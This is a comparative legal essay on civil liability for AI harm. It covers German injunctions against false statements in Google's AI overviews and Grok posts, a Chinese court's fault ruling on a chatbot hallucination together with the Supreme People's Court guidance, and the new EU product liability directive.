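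The German and Spanish courts reversed the burden of proof for different reasons. In the fowl plague case, the German court made the manufacturer prove it had taken care because the manufacturer had the evidence, however dangerous or harmless its business was. The Spanish court relied on the risk itself, which is a much looser basis because almost any activity carries some risk. That helps explain why the Spanish court had to retreat and the German one did not.

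### The same lorry in Berlin and Paris

Suppose a firm's lorry hits a pedestrian in 1925. The lorry has no defects, the driver is an employee, and nobody can show that he did anything wrong.

In Berlin the pedestrian claims from the firm under the Act of 1909. She has to prove that the lorry hit her and what her injuries cost. The firm has to prove that the accident was an inevitable event, so if nobody knows exactly how it happened, the firm pays. If witnesses say that she stepped out from behind a parked van and that the driver could not have reacted better, she gets nothing. Even if she wins, the Act caps her damages and gives her nothing for pain. The firm may also be unable to pay, as Germany did not require motorists to insure until 1939.

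In Paris she loses unless article 1384 applies, and in 1925 judges did not yet agree that it covered a lorry with a driver at the wheel. If her case is still running after the *Jand'heur* ruling of February 1930, she recovers her whole loss unless the firm proves force majeure or another outside cause. In 1925 a Berlin lawyer, unlike a Paris one, could have told her that she had a claim and the most she could recover.

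## False statements by AI search in German courts

German courts have begun to apply the general clauses of their civil code to AI, mostly in cases about false statements. They rely mainly on §1004, under which landowners had tried and failed to stop licensed railways. Courts have extended it by analogy from property to other protected interests, including reputation. Companies can use it too, because German law protects their business reputation.

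The most detailed ruling came from the Munich Regional Court I, a court of first instance, on 28 May 2026. It concerned Google's AI overviews, the short AI-generated answers that appear with the usual list of links in search results.

### Two publishers and a supposed scam

The claimants were a publishing house, which sells its titles through the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for the shop's name and *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested.

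According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed features of the alleged scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, and ended with advice on what to do. Six days later, another search produced a similar text, which added that the shop sent bills for phone calls that never took place. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different company. The warning did not mention the publishers, and none of the other linked pages connected them with that company.

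The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the overviews had changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

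The court granted most of what the publishers wanted in an interim injunction, a provisional order that a court can make without a full trial. It forbade Google to claim, as the two overviews had done, that the publishing house

- ran scams or had links to the companies in question,
- lured customers into subscriptions or billed them for invented phone calls,
- kept demanding money from customers who had already paid,
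- often changed its name so that people could not trace it,
- withheld digital content that customers had bought, or ignored their enquiries.

The second publisher obtained a nearly identical order, without the point about phone calls. For each breach, the court can fine Google up to €250,000, payable to the state, or detain members of its management for up to six months. The order also applies outside Germany.

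Google argued that an order was unnecessary because the texts had already disappeared. The judges replied that Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty clause, and that it could not rule out its algorithms producing the same claims again. This will probably be a problem for any operator of generative AI, because the system writes a new text for every search and the operator cannot simply delete a false claim the way a newspaper can delete an article.

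### Direct and indirect interferers

Under §1004, the person responsible for an interference, called the interferer (*Störer*), must stop it even if he is not at fault. A direct interferer causes the harm through his own conduct. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to harm that someone else causes, for instance by supporting or exploiting an act that he had the legal power to prevent.

Unlike a direct interferer, an indirect one usually has to act only once he knows about the problem. A man who posts a lie about his neighbour is a direct interferer from the start, while the operator of a search engine that links to the post is an indirect one. Under a 2018 ruling of the Bundesgerichtshof, the operator must act only after specific notice of a violation that is clear at first glance. In a January 2026 ruling published in Gesetze Bayern, the state's law database, Munich's higher regional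 court likewise treated a social network as only an indirect interferer for the fake profiles that people had set up on it.

An operator loses this protection if it makes other people's content its own. It does so if a reasonable average user would think it is taking responsibility for the content, but the Bundesgerichtshof has told courts to be cautious about finding this. Google therefore argued that it was an indirect interferer at most, and that neither complaint had pointed to an obvious violation.

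### Why the overview was Google's own statement

The Munich judges looked first at the text, which did more than list pages. It answered the question with "Yes", used its own wording, sorted the material under headings that no source contained, and gave the reader advice. It also contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The judges held Google responsible for the results because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the AI's algorithms.

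This last argument is close to the French test of custody. The judges did not ask whether anyone at Google could have foreseen the sentence about scams. Because §1004 does not require fault, they also did not need to hold that running such a system is itself a fault, as their predecessors in Munich did for locomotives in 1861.

Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression. The court classed the phrase about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is harsh or unreasonable. But the court gave that protection little weight because an algorithm had generated the text, which did not express anyone's conviction, and because the opinion rested mainly on a false connection with another company.

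For several of the factual claims, the result depended on the burden of proof. Under German law, anyone who makes a claim that seriously damages someone's reputation must prove that it is true. Google produced critical customer reviews, some of them complaining about unfilled orders and unjustified reminders. The court held that reviews by unknown people do not prove that the complaints are true, and that Google had not shown that it had checked them. The publishers failed to stop the claim that they worked with a certain debt collector. Using a debt collector is not disgraceful enough to shift the burden to Google, so the publishers had to disprove the claim, and their sworn statement did not address it.

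### The rules that protect hosts and search engines

In 2018 the Bundesgerichtshof gave practical reasons for treating search engines leniently. Nobody could make sensible use of the internet without them, so a general duty to check every page would endanger a business that the law approves and society wants. The operator also has no contact with the people who write the pages, so it cannot easily find out whether a claim is true.

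LG München I found that neither reason applied to the overviews. People can find what they need through links alone, so an overview is convenient but not essential. Google can also compare its own text with the source pages without contacting anyone. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but offered nothing to support this.

Search engines thus enjoy partial protection for much the same reason that licensed railways were safe from orders to stop their trains. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a comment for an Oxford law blog, Vetrugno concludes that the privilege ends where a service is no longer indispensable. The Munich reasoning therefore depends on how people search. If most people start to rely on AI answers and seldom open a list of links, a later court could find the answers as necessary as the links are now.

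Google also cited a 2013 ruling in which the Bundesgerichtshof held a search engine operator responsible in principle for its autocomplete suggestions, but only once it knows of a possible violation. The Munich judges saw an important difference between suggesting a question and answering it. The EU's Digital Services Act did not help Google either, because it protects hosts that store other people's content, and the overview was not other people's content. The Act also leaves national courts free to order a provider to end an infringement.

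The court's best argument is that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, people affected by a false claim that took some checking to refute could hold nobody liable. The publishers could not sue whoever wrote the linked pages over the supposed connection to the dubious company, because those pages had never mentioned it.

The judges said that a court might consider requiring the operator to check an overview only after someone has complained about it, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. The label "direct interferer" suggests that Google is responsible as soon as the text appears. If a complaint is necessary, Google can leave a false claim in place until its victim happens to find it, which may take a long time when the text differs from one search to the next. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests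 that the duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search engines than whose statement the overview is. The court did not limit that duty to obvious violations.

### "Users can check the links"

Google also argued that the links show users the source of the information, and that people know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that being able to disprove a statement does not free its author from liability. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. A false headline on the front page is unlawful if it makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page.

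An overview is likewise complete in itself, and the judges found nothing in these two to suggest they might be unreliable. Further explanations appeared only if the user clicked a three-dot symbol. The court added that if everyone distrusted overviews and opened every link, the function would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

A general notice that AI makes mistakes would probably not be enough under the court's reasoning about headlines, because readers would not learn from it that this publisher is honest. A more prominent notice might have been harder to dismiss, but it would have the same problem.

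### Grok and Campact

The Hamburg Regional Court had dealt with a chatbot case eight months earlier. Grok, made by xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 6 August 2025 its account replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the remark that a high share of its funds came from the federal budget.

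Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, Campact does not have the tax privileges of a charity. In its order of 23 September 2025, LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited xAI from repeating the claim, with the same maximum fine as in Munich. xAI had to show that the claim was true but submitted nothing on the point, although it had the opportunity to respond.

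The court dealt with the AI question in a few sentences. It reasoned that users do not discount posts on Grok's account just because a machine writes them, and may even give them more weight because the chatbot describes its answers as fact-based. It found that xAI had made the posts its own by presenting them on its account.

The facts were easier than those in Munich, because the reply was a fixed public post on an account the company ran and was still online when the court ruled. The order is also a weak precedent, because the court decided without a hearing and did not discuss the difference between direct and indirect interferers.

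### The perfume case in Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, the Berlin Regional Court II rejected a claim against Google over the same function. The claimant sold branded perfumes. When users asked for "fragrance twins", cheap imitations of well-known scents, the overviews named firms that made them and linked to their shops. AI Mode, the part of Google's search where users can ask the AI questions and follow-ups, did the same. The claimant relied on EU trademark law and the German statute against unfair competition.

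Under EU law, a firm infringes a trademark only if it controls the use of the sign and uses it in its own commercial communication. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google does not use a trademark merely by letting advertisers book it as a keyword. LG Berlin II (2026) decided that Google did not use the trademarks in its AI overviews either. The court reasoned that an attentive user understands the overviews as a new format for search results and does not expect them to contain Google's own content. It also found that Google had no decisive influence on the answers, which depended on what third parties had published. Advertisements for imitations appeared above some of the overviews, but this did not change the result.

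The claim under the unfair competition statute failed because a perfume seller and a search engine do not compete. Google was not paid for the links and had no part in selling the imitations, so any benefit to the imitators was a side effect.

### Do Munich and Berlin conflict?

The two results are compatible, because the Berlin judges could have treated the overviews as Google's own text and still dismissed the trademark claim. A magazine that prints a list of cheap imitations of a perfume is the author of the list, but it does not use the perfume's brand to advertise its own goods. The claimant had also said expressly that its case was not about Google's failure to act after a complaint, so the court did not have to examine liability for that.

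The courts' reasons are harder to reconcile, because they gave opposite answers on whether Google had made the content its own in the eyes of an ordinary user. The law firm SKW Schwarz regards the core question in the two cases as essentially the same (*KI Flash*, 2026).

The courts may have differed because the Munich overview contained invented claims, while the perfume seller did not complain that the AI had misreported its sources. The Berlin court's view that the content depends on third parties is plausible for an accurate summary, but not for a claim that no third party made. The rulings still conflict, however, because the Munich court also held Google responsible for complaints that may have come from customer reviews, on the ground that Google's system had reworded them.

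Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that the texts arise dynamically from users' questions and outside sources, and that treating each one as the provider's statement could lead to overly restrictive moderation. That risk is real, and the Munich court answered mainly that Google had not proved it. But the Munich court was more realistic about who controls the text. The Berlin court found that Google has no decisive influence, yet the same judgment describes an AI that follows its systems' instructions for summarising the pages it retrieves. Google writes those instructions, or at least decides which ones to use.

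### Aachen and the appeals

The newest ruling follows the one from Munich. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that on 28 August 2026 a doctor learned from a colleague what Google's AI Mode produced for a search of his name with the German word for suspension from duty. The text attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that all concerned another former professor. He wrote to Google that day, but it replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September did not help either.

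On 24 September the Aachen Regional Court banned the statements. It agreed with the Munich court that such answers are new statements that the operator can check, and added that Google had known the facts and refused to act. The judges also thought that Google's own AI would have detected the mistake if Google had given it the doctor's objections. They may be right, but a person comparing the text with its sources would be a safer check, because the same kind of system had just confused two professors. Google had received two complaints, so the case did not settle whether an operator is responsible before it receives one.

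Google announced in June that it would appeal the Munich judgment, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No appeal ruling was known by early December. The case could not go from the higher regional court to the Bundesgerichtshof, because German procedure does not allow a further appeal on points of law in injunction proceedings. The parties would first have to bring an ordinary action.

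A case from the higher regional court in Hamm may reach the Bundesgerichtshof sooner. On 12 May 2026 that court based a similar duty on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal. Vetrugno groups this ruling with those from Munich and Hamburg and with a September 2025 decision from Frankfurt, which accepted in principle that false overviews can breach competition law. He thinks the courts are converging on holding the operator responsible, but he does not mention the Berlin judgment.

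In another case, decided on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I held that the operators of a language model are liable when its output infringes copyright, because they control the act (summarised in Gesetze Bayern, 2025). A user who provokes the output can take over that control, but a simple prompt is not enough. An appeal is pending before the higher regional court. In the publishers' case, Google could hardly have blamed the user for asking about a scam, since its own program had suggested the word.

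### Orders to stop

The Munich, Hamburg and Aachen courts ordered companies to stop making certain statements but did not award damages. §1004 does not provide compensation for lost sales, so publishers seeking it would normally have to prove fault under §823. They would also have to show that customers had stayed away because of the overview, which is difficult when nobody knows who read it. Google's failure to correct the text after the complaints would be their best evidence of fault. For the days before the first complaint, they would need to identify a precaution that Google should have taken.

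All three orders also concern reputation. A false text does harm for as long as people can read it, so even a late order to remove it is valuable. When a machine has injured someone, an order against repetition protects only the next person. The Munich court's reasoning about who controls the AI could still help the injured person identify the defendant, but she would also have to prove fault unless a strict liability statute applied. The German judges did not have to decide what counts as fault when an AI system makes a mistake, but a Chinese court has decided this in a claim for compensation over a false answer.

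## Fault as the rule for AI harm in Chinese courts

China has a civil code but no comprehensive AI statute, so its judges have to apply general rules to harm caused by AI, as French and German judges did with boilers and airships.

### The campus that did not exist

On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and the answer described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if the information was wrong. It acknowledged the mistake only after he supplied the university's admissions information, and it also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

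Liang sued the company that developed and ran the chatbot, claiming 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The court published a summary on 29 December 2025 but not the judgment. The fullest English account of the reasoning is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026).

Liang argued first that the promise bound the company. The court replied that only people, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations can make a binding declaration under Chinese law. But a company can also bind itself through a machine, as an online shop does when its system confirms an order, so the court also considered whether the promise expressed the company's will. It found no evidence that the company had used the chatbot to convey an intention to pay, and held that Liang could not reasonably rely on the chatbot's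 text because the output of generative AI is inherently uncertain.

This reasoning is convincing on the facts of Liang's case, since no sensible person expects a company to pay a stranger 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a campus. It would be less convincing if an airline's refund chatbot promised a customer a refund. The court tied its reasoning to the facts before it, so it did not decide a case like the airline's.

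### A service or a product

Liang also argued that the false information had misled him. If the chatbot was a product, the company could be liable for a defect even if it had been careful. If it was a service, article 1165 of the civil code applied, and Liang had to prove fault.

The court chose fault liability over strict liability, partly because government rules from 2023 regulate chatbots like the one at issue as "generative artificial intelligence services". According to Dai, Li and Yuan (2026) in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, the court also reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and that there is no workable standard for testing its quality. It found that the provider cannot properly foresee or control the answers, which do not normally pose a high risk, and that strict liability would place an unreasonable burden on providers.

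The label in the government rules is weak support, because officials chose it to regulate the industry, not to decide who pays for harm. The point about testing is stronger, because an inspector knows what a sound boiler looks like, whereas a chatbot may have to answer questions on any subject. But the claim that the provider cannot control the answers conflicts with the Munich court's view that Google controls its overviews. The EU has also taken a different approach and now counts software as a product.

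Chinese courts do apply product liability to software inside a physical machine. Dai and colleagues describe a case from Huaihua about an electric car whose automatic emergency braking worked much less well than advertised. Although the manual warned that the system only assisted the driver, the court found that it fell short of the safety a consumer could reasonably expect.

### What the provider had to do

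After choosing fault liability, the court had to decide what a careful provider does. It treated the duty of care as varying with the technology and how it is used.

| Subject | What the court required | What it found in Liang's case |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or harmful content | Strict review | The false campus was inaccurate, not illegal |
| Accuracy | The industry's usual technical measures, with no guarantee of a correct answer | The company had completed the required security filing and showed several layers of safeguards |
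| Warnings | Prominent notice that AI produced the content and may be wrong, with extra warnings on questions of personal or property safety | Notices appeared on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface |
| Health, psychological counselling and emotional companionship | Higher technical standards and special safety measures | The chatbot was a general one |

The accuracy standard is lenient because a provider needs only to reach the market average. It would have helped the German maker of the fowl plague vaccine, which lost its case despite following normal practice.

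The court had good reason to give more weight to warnings than the Munich judges did. Liang himself had seen the notices and could check the university's website. The Munich publishers took no part in the search, and a warning to the person searching did little to protect their reputation.

Liang would probably have lost under strict liability too. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court found that he had shown no actual harm, because the false information had not affected his later decisions. The ruling therefore gives little indication of how a court would treat a user who suffered a serious loss. CTILS leaves open what safeguards a provider would need if a hallucination leads to mental harm or death, especially among children or other vulnerable users.

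### The Opinions of September 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, known as the Opinions. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that they are a judicial policy document, which ranks below legislation and formal judicial interpretations. They create no new law, but they carry considerable practical authority because they show lower courts how the highest court wants them to apply existing law.

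Chinese courts received guidance on deepfakes, chatbots and cars in one day. Article 5 of the French code would have forbidden such guidance, and French judges took 45 years to get from the tug boiler case to a definition of custody. But the Chinese guidance rests on few decided cases. *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), a People's Court Daily account of the drafting, acknowledges that judicial experience was still thin. The drafters left out two disputed copyright questions for that reason.

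Article 3 makes fault the default. Unless a statute provides for strict liability or a presumption of fault, the victim must prove fault under article 1165, as Liang had to. The drafters thought the civil code required this. The rule resembles the German enumeration principle but restricts judges more, because they need a statute even to presume fault.

The article, which the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) prints in full, also lists what judges should consider when they assess fault:

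- the setting in which someone used the AI, and how autonomous it was
- how transparent the technology and the information about it were
- the potential risks and how far they reached
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm

The list does not weight the factors, and some could point either way. A highly autonomous system leaves its user with less control, which is a reason to expect more care from the developer. But its actions may also be harder for the developer to predict, which is a reason to excuse the developer. The law professor Fang Jianzhong welcomes the Opinions but thinks the standard for finding fault is still hard to apply (Fang (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢"安全带"*).

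### Liability after a complaint

Article 7 covers false or intrusive AI-generated text that harms someone's reputation or privacy. The victim can notify the provider, giving preliminary evidence and their real identity. The provider must then act in time, for instance by stopping the system from generating the content, or it is liable for the damage. A user who deliberately prompts the AI to produce such content is also liable.

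The drafters borrowed this rule from article 1195 of the code, which protects platforms that host other people's posts. They saw harm through generative AI as closely similar to older kinds of online harm, a comparison the Munich judges had rejected for Google's overviews. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, defended the rule by arguing that a provider cannot foresee every prompt or check an enormous volume of answers one by one, but can act once someone points out a problem.

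That defence is reasonable for the first false answer, but less so when the person does not know that a chatbot is calling him a criminal. The court's judicial committee, which reviewed the draft, saw a related danger and would not rule out article 1197 of the code, which makes a platform liable without notice if it knew or should have known about the infringement. The text of article 7 does not include this exception, so its effect depends on judges following the commentary that the drafters published with the article.

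Under article 7 the Aachen doctor could probably have claimed compensation, since he complained to Google and it refused to act. People's Court Daily also mentions a Chinese ruling that held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge. Article 7 does not cover someone like Liang, who complained about an inaccurate answer to his own question and would still have to rely on the general fault rule.

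### Cars that assist the driver

The Opinions keep AI in physical products under product liability, which makes the maker liable for defects even when it is not at fault. To decide whether such a product is defective, judges consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn on its own and how much control the user had, as Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026) explains.

In accidents involving automated cars or cars with driver assistance, judges first apply the ordinary traffic rules to decide which side must pay. They then look at the cause, and if a defect in the car contributed, the maker or seller can be liable. An (2026) reports in *读懂最高法新规* that the drafters think these existing rules should apply until the legislature makes special ones.

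Suppose a car's assistance system fails to recognise a stopped lorry while the driver is looking at his phone, and the car injures a road worker. The worker can sue both the driver and the manufacturer. Under article 1172 of the code, each pays according to his share of responsibility, or half each if the court cannot tell the shares apart. The drafters argue that this helps victims when the driver has little money and too little insurance. The worker does gain a second defendant, but if the driver cannot pay his share, the worker cannot collect it from the manufacturer under this rule. Teffaine's widow was better off, because the tug's owners owed her the full sum and had to pursue the builder themselves.

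The Opinions contain no matching rule for fully automated driving. Zhang Li, a law dean whom An interviewed, says such a car has no driver whose mistake could be weighed against the defect. He thinks passengers might still have some duty to supervise the car, but hardly any such cars are on the road outside trials. In August 2026, the legislature first considered a draft revision of the road traffic law that would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences committed while automated driving is switched on (Liu Xi, 2026, *"临危甩锅"成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*). The proposed rule concerns penalties, so it would not by itself decide who compensates an injured person.

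### Protecting a young industry

The Supreme People's Court said it chose fault liability because the technology and the industry were still at an early stage. Its president, Zhang Jun, had told the national legislature in March that courts understood the "margin for error" in technological innovation (Dang 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*).

There is a serious argument for requiring fault. A general chatbot answers millions of questions on subjects its provider never chose. Some answers will be wrong whatever the provider does, and under strict liability the provider would have to pay for the harm they cause. It could respond by raising prices, refusing more questions or closing the service, and some people would then lose correct answers. A large company might bear the cost, but Cheng (2026), in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, expects the open-source community and small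 developers to collapse first. Under the Opinions, courts may also clear developers who release code modules free of charge and disclose their functions and safety risks.

Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University puts the case more strongly in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026). He considers a failure to develop the greatest danger, and thinks fault liability keeps companies from being constantly punished.

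But the industry's youth cannot be the whole reason for the fault rule, because automated cars are new too and their makers remain strictly liable for defects. A better justification is that a chatbot's wrong answer usually does less harm than a defective car, and the user can often check it. That reasoning fits the wrong answer about a campus in Liang's case, but not medical advice that injures someone, which is why the Hangzhou court's higher standard for health services matters.

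The judicial committee worried about going too far. Its members wanted judges to restrain developers' pursuit of profit, and insisted that any company taking the profits must also accept the liability. Saleilles and Josserand had made much the same argument about boilers, but concluded that fault should not be required.

### Proving fault inside a model

The main objection to the fault rule is that fault can be hard for victims to prove. Cheng notes that the developer has the algorithms and the operator has the data, while the victim often has nothing. If Liang had missed a real deadline because he was preparing an application to the invented campus, he would have had to show, without seeing the company's test results, its filters or other users' complaints, that its precautions fell short.

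In the vaccine case, the German judges reversed the burden of proof. The Chinese court left the burden on the victim and tried to improve his access to evidence instead. If a party refuses without good reason to produce documents or electronic data it holds, the judge may accept the other side's claim that the evidence would have harmed the refusing party's case. Under article 17, judges must also guide the parties on what to prove, and use experts and technical investigators where the facts require it. In traffic cases, they can order manufacturers, sellers and operators to hand over complete driving records. Complete records matter because some driver-assistance systems switch themselves off a second before a collision.

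Copyright owners get the most help. They need only show initial facts, for example that the AI generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to their work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence on its training data, its training process and how the model operates. Liu Yan (2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* that Li Jian, a judge of the Supreme People's Court, justified this rule on the grounds that AI is complex and opaque and that outsiders cannot obtain the evidence. Patients who followed bad advice from a chatbot face the same obstacles, but the Opinions give them no equivalent rule.

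The difficulty is smaller than it appears, because the Hangzhou court judged the company by its precautions. A claimant does not have to explain why a model invented a campus, which even its developers may be unable to do, but does need records of what the company tested, what it knew and what it did in response. A judge can draw conclusions from a refusal to hand over records only if the company kept them. In Liang's case the company volunteered evidence of its safeguards, which a company with poor safeguards would have little reason to do.

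## What European statutes cover when AI causes harm

A person injured by AI in the European Union can rely on product liability laws as well as older civil code articles. A 1985 directive required each member state to pass a national law making manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not at fault. France passed its version in 1998. The replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly covers AI and applies to products that firms place on the market after 8 December 2026.

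The new directive originally covered products released after 9 December 2026, while the old one stops covering products released from that date. Products released on the day itself would have fallen under neither law. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed the gap. Older AI systems stay under the 1985 rules unless an update or their own continued learning changes them substantially. The new directive treats a substantially changed system as released again, so a major update would probably bring an old chatbot under the new rules.

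### Software as a product

The new directive counts software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The Hangzhou court made Liang prove fault partly because it classed the chatbot as a service. A chatbot provider in the EU could not avoid strict liability on that ground.

Information, however, is not a product, and the preamble gives media files and e-books as examples. Suppose a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and a user follows the advice and ends up in hospital. The provider could argue that information harmed him, as if he had read the advice in an e-book. The user could reply that the program that produced the advice was defective. The directive does not settle the point, but the user's argument seems better, because the preamble addresses damage that software causes by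 running, and a chatbot writes its text only by running.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

### Who has to pay

The manufacturer is liable, and so is a firm that puts its own name on a product someone else made. If a start-up sells a health app that runs on another company's AI model, and a defect in the model injures a user, she can claim her whole loss from either firm and leave the two firms to divide the cost. Under the Chinese rule on driver assistance, the injured road worker could collect from each defendant only that defendant's share.

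If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither in the EU, she can also claim from the firm that stores and ships the product. If she cannot identify any of these parties, a distributor must pay unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month.

This list does not include deployers. A hospital that uses a diagnostic AI is liable under the directive only if it also counts as a manufacturer, for instance because it built the system for its own use or substantially modified one it bought.

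### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Judges must consider how people can be expected to use the product, including foreseeable misuse caused by inattention. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so notices like those in Liang's case would help a provider less.

Judges must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the European Union's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, treated unforeseeable answers as a reason against strict liability.

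It is still hard to say how much safety people may expect from a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. The directive lists circumstances to consider but sets no standard. Courts will probably have to work out the meaning of "defective" case by case, as they did with the general clauses of the old codes.

A boiler maker can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the boiler, but a software maker that still controls its software cannot use this defence if the defect lies in the program, an update or the lack of a necessary security update. This resembles custody of structure in French law. The maker's liability does not fall because a hacker exploited the flaw, but a victim who carelessly failed to install an update may recover less.

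### Proving the defect

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and may require it to compile new documents from information it already has. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. This includes products that lack a legally required log, so a company cannot benefit from failing to keep those records. The court presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction too. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, the kind of accident that Mme Pouyanne had to take to the Cour de cassation.

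For AI, the most useful presumption applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then has to show only that a defect is likely, or that the defect likely caused her injury. The preamble mentions cases where she would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. The German vaccine ruling of 1968 eased only the proof of fault, while the directive makes fault irrelevant and eases proof of the defect itself. That suits AI better, because a victim usually knows what the system did to her but cannot tell why.

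### Defects that nobody could have found

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Courts must judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the firm knew. According to the preamble, if the product remains under the manufacturer's control, courts must consider knowledge throughout that period. A developer that still controls its product therefore cannot rely on its ignorance at launch if researchers find the flaw a year later and the developer does nothing.

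The value of this defence to AI developers depends on how broadly a court describes the defect. Chatbots are well known to invent things, so a court that calls the defect unreliability will reject the defence. If the court instead looks at the particular failure that hurt the claimant, the developer may be able to show that no available test would have revealed it. The broad description fits better with the preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour, but developers will contest it because it would make the defence of little use to them.

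States can depart from the defence. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering. A state can now remove it only for specific categories of products and in the public interest, and must first notify the European Commission. Those categories could perhaps include some AI systems, but a judge deciding a case cannot give that notice.

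### Which losses count

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional use. If a defective AI agent deletes every file on a self-employed translator's computer, she can claim the cost of restoring her family photographs if she has no backup, but she cannot claim for her clients' texts or the fees she loses as a result.

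Compensation includes financial losses that follow from covered damage, such as wages lost during a hospital stay, but a financial loss alone does not qualify. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's position, which leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The directive forbids contract terms that exclude liability to an injured person, but the ban does not help a customer whose only loss is money.

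The directive bars contracts and national laws from capping liability for the losses it covers. *Product liability extended*, by the German chamber organisation DIHK, lists the end of liability ceilings among the main changes for German firms. The €500 threshold for property damage also disappears, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

### National laws in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their laws. The Bundestag voted on 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the German Act applies from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria will miss the deadline. Its consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

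Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. France had not published a draft. Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta had made no publicly known progress.

A directive does not by itself allow one private party to sue another. In countries that miss the deadline for adopting it, victims will have to rely on the old national law until the new one takes effect, and judges must interpret that old law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. Courts there may soon have to decide whether a law written for physical products such as kettles and cars can cover a chatbot.

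### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed another directive for AI claims based on fault under national law. It could have helped people the product rules didn't cover, such as victims of a careless deployer. They would still have had to prove fault, but courts could then have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

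Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applicants but fails to train the staff who supervise it, and the system wrongly rejects a qualified woman. She may be able to prove that the company was careless, but she would struggle to prove that trained supervisors would have noticed the mistake. The proposed presumption would have required the company to disprove the link between its carelessness and her rejection.

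The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). It wanted to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

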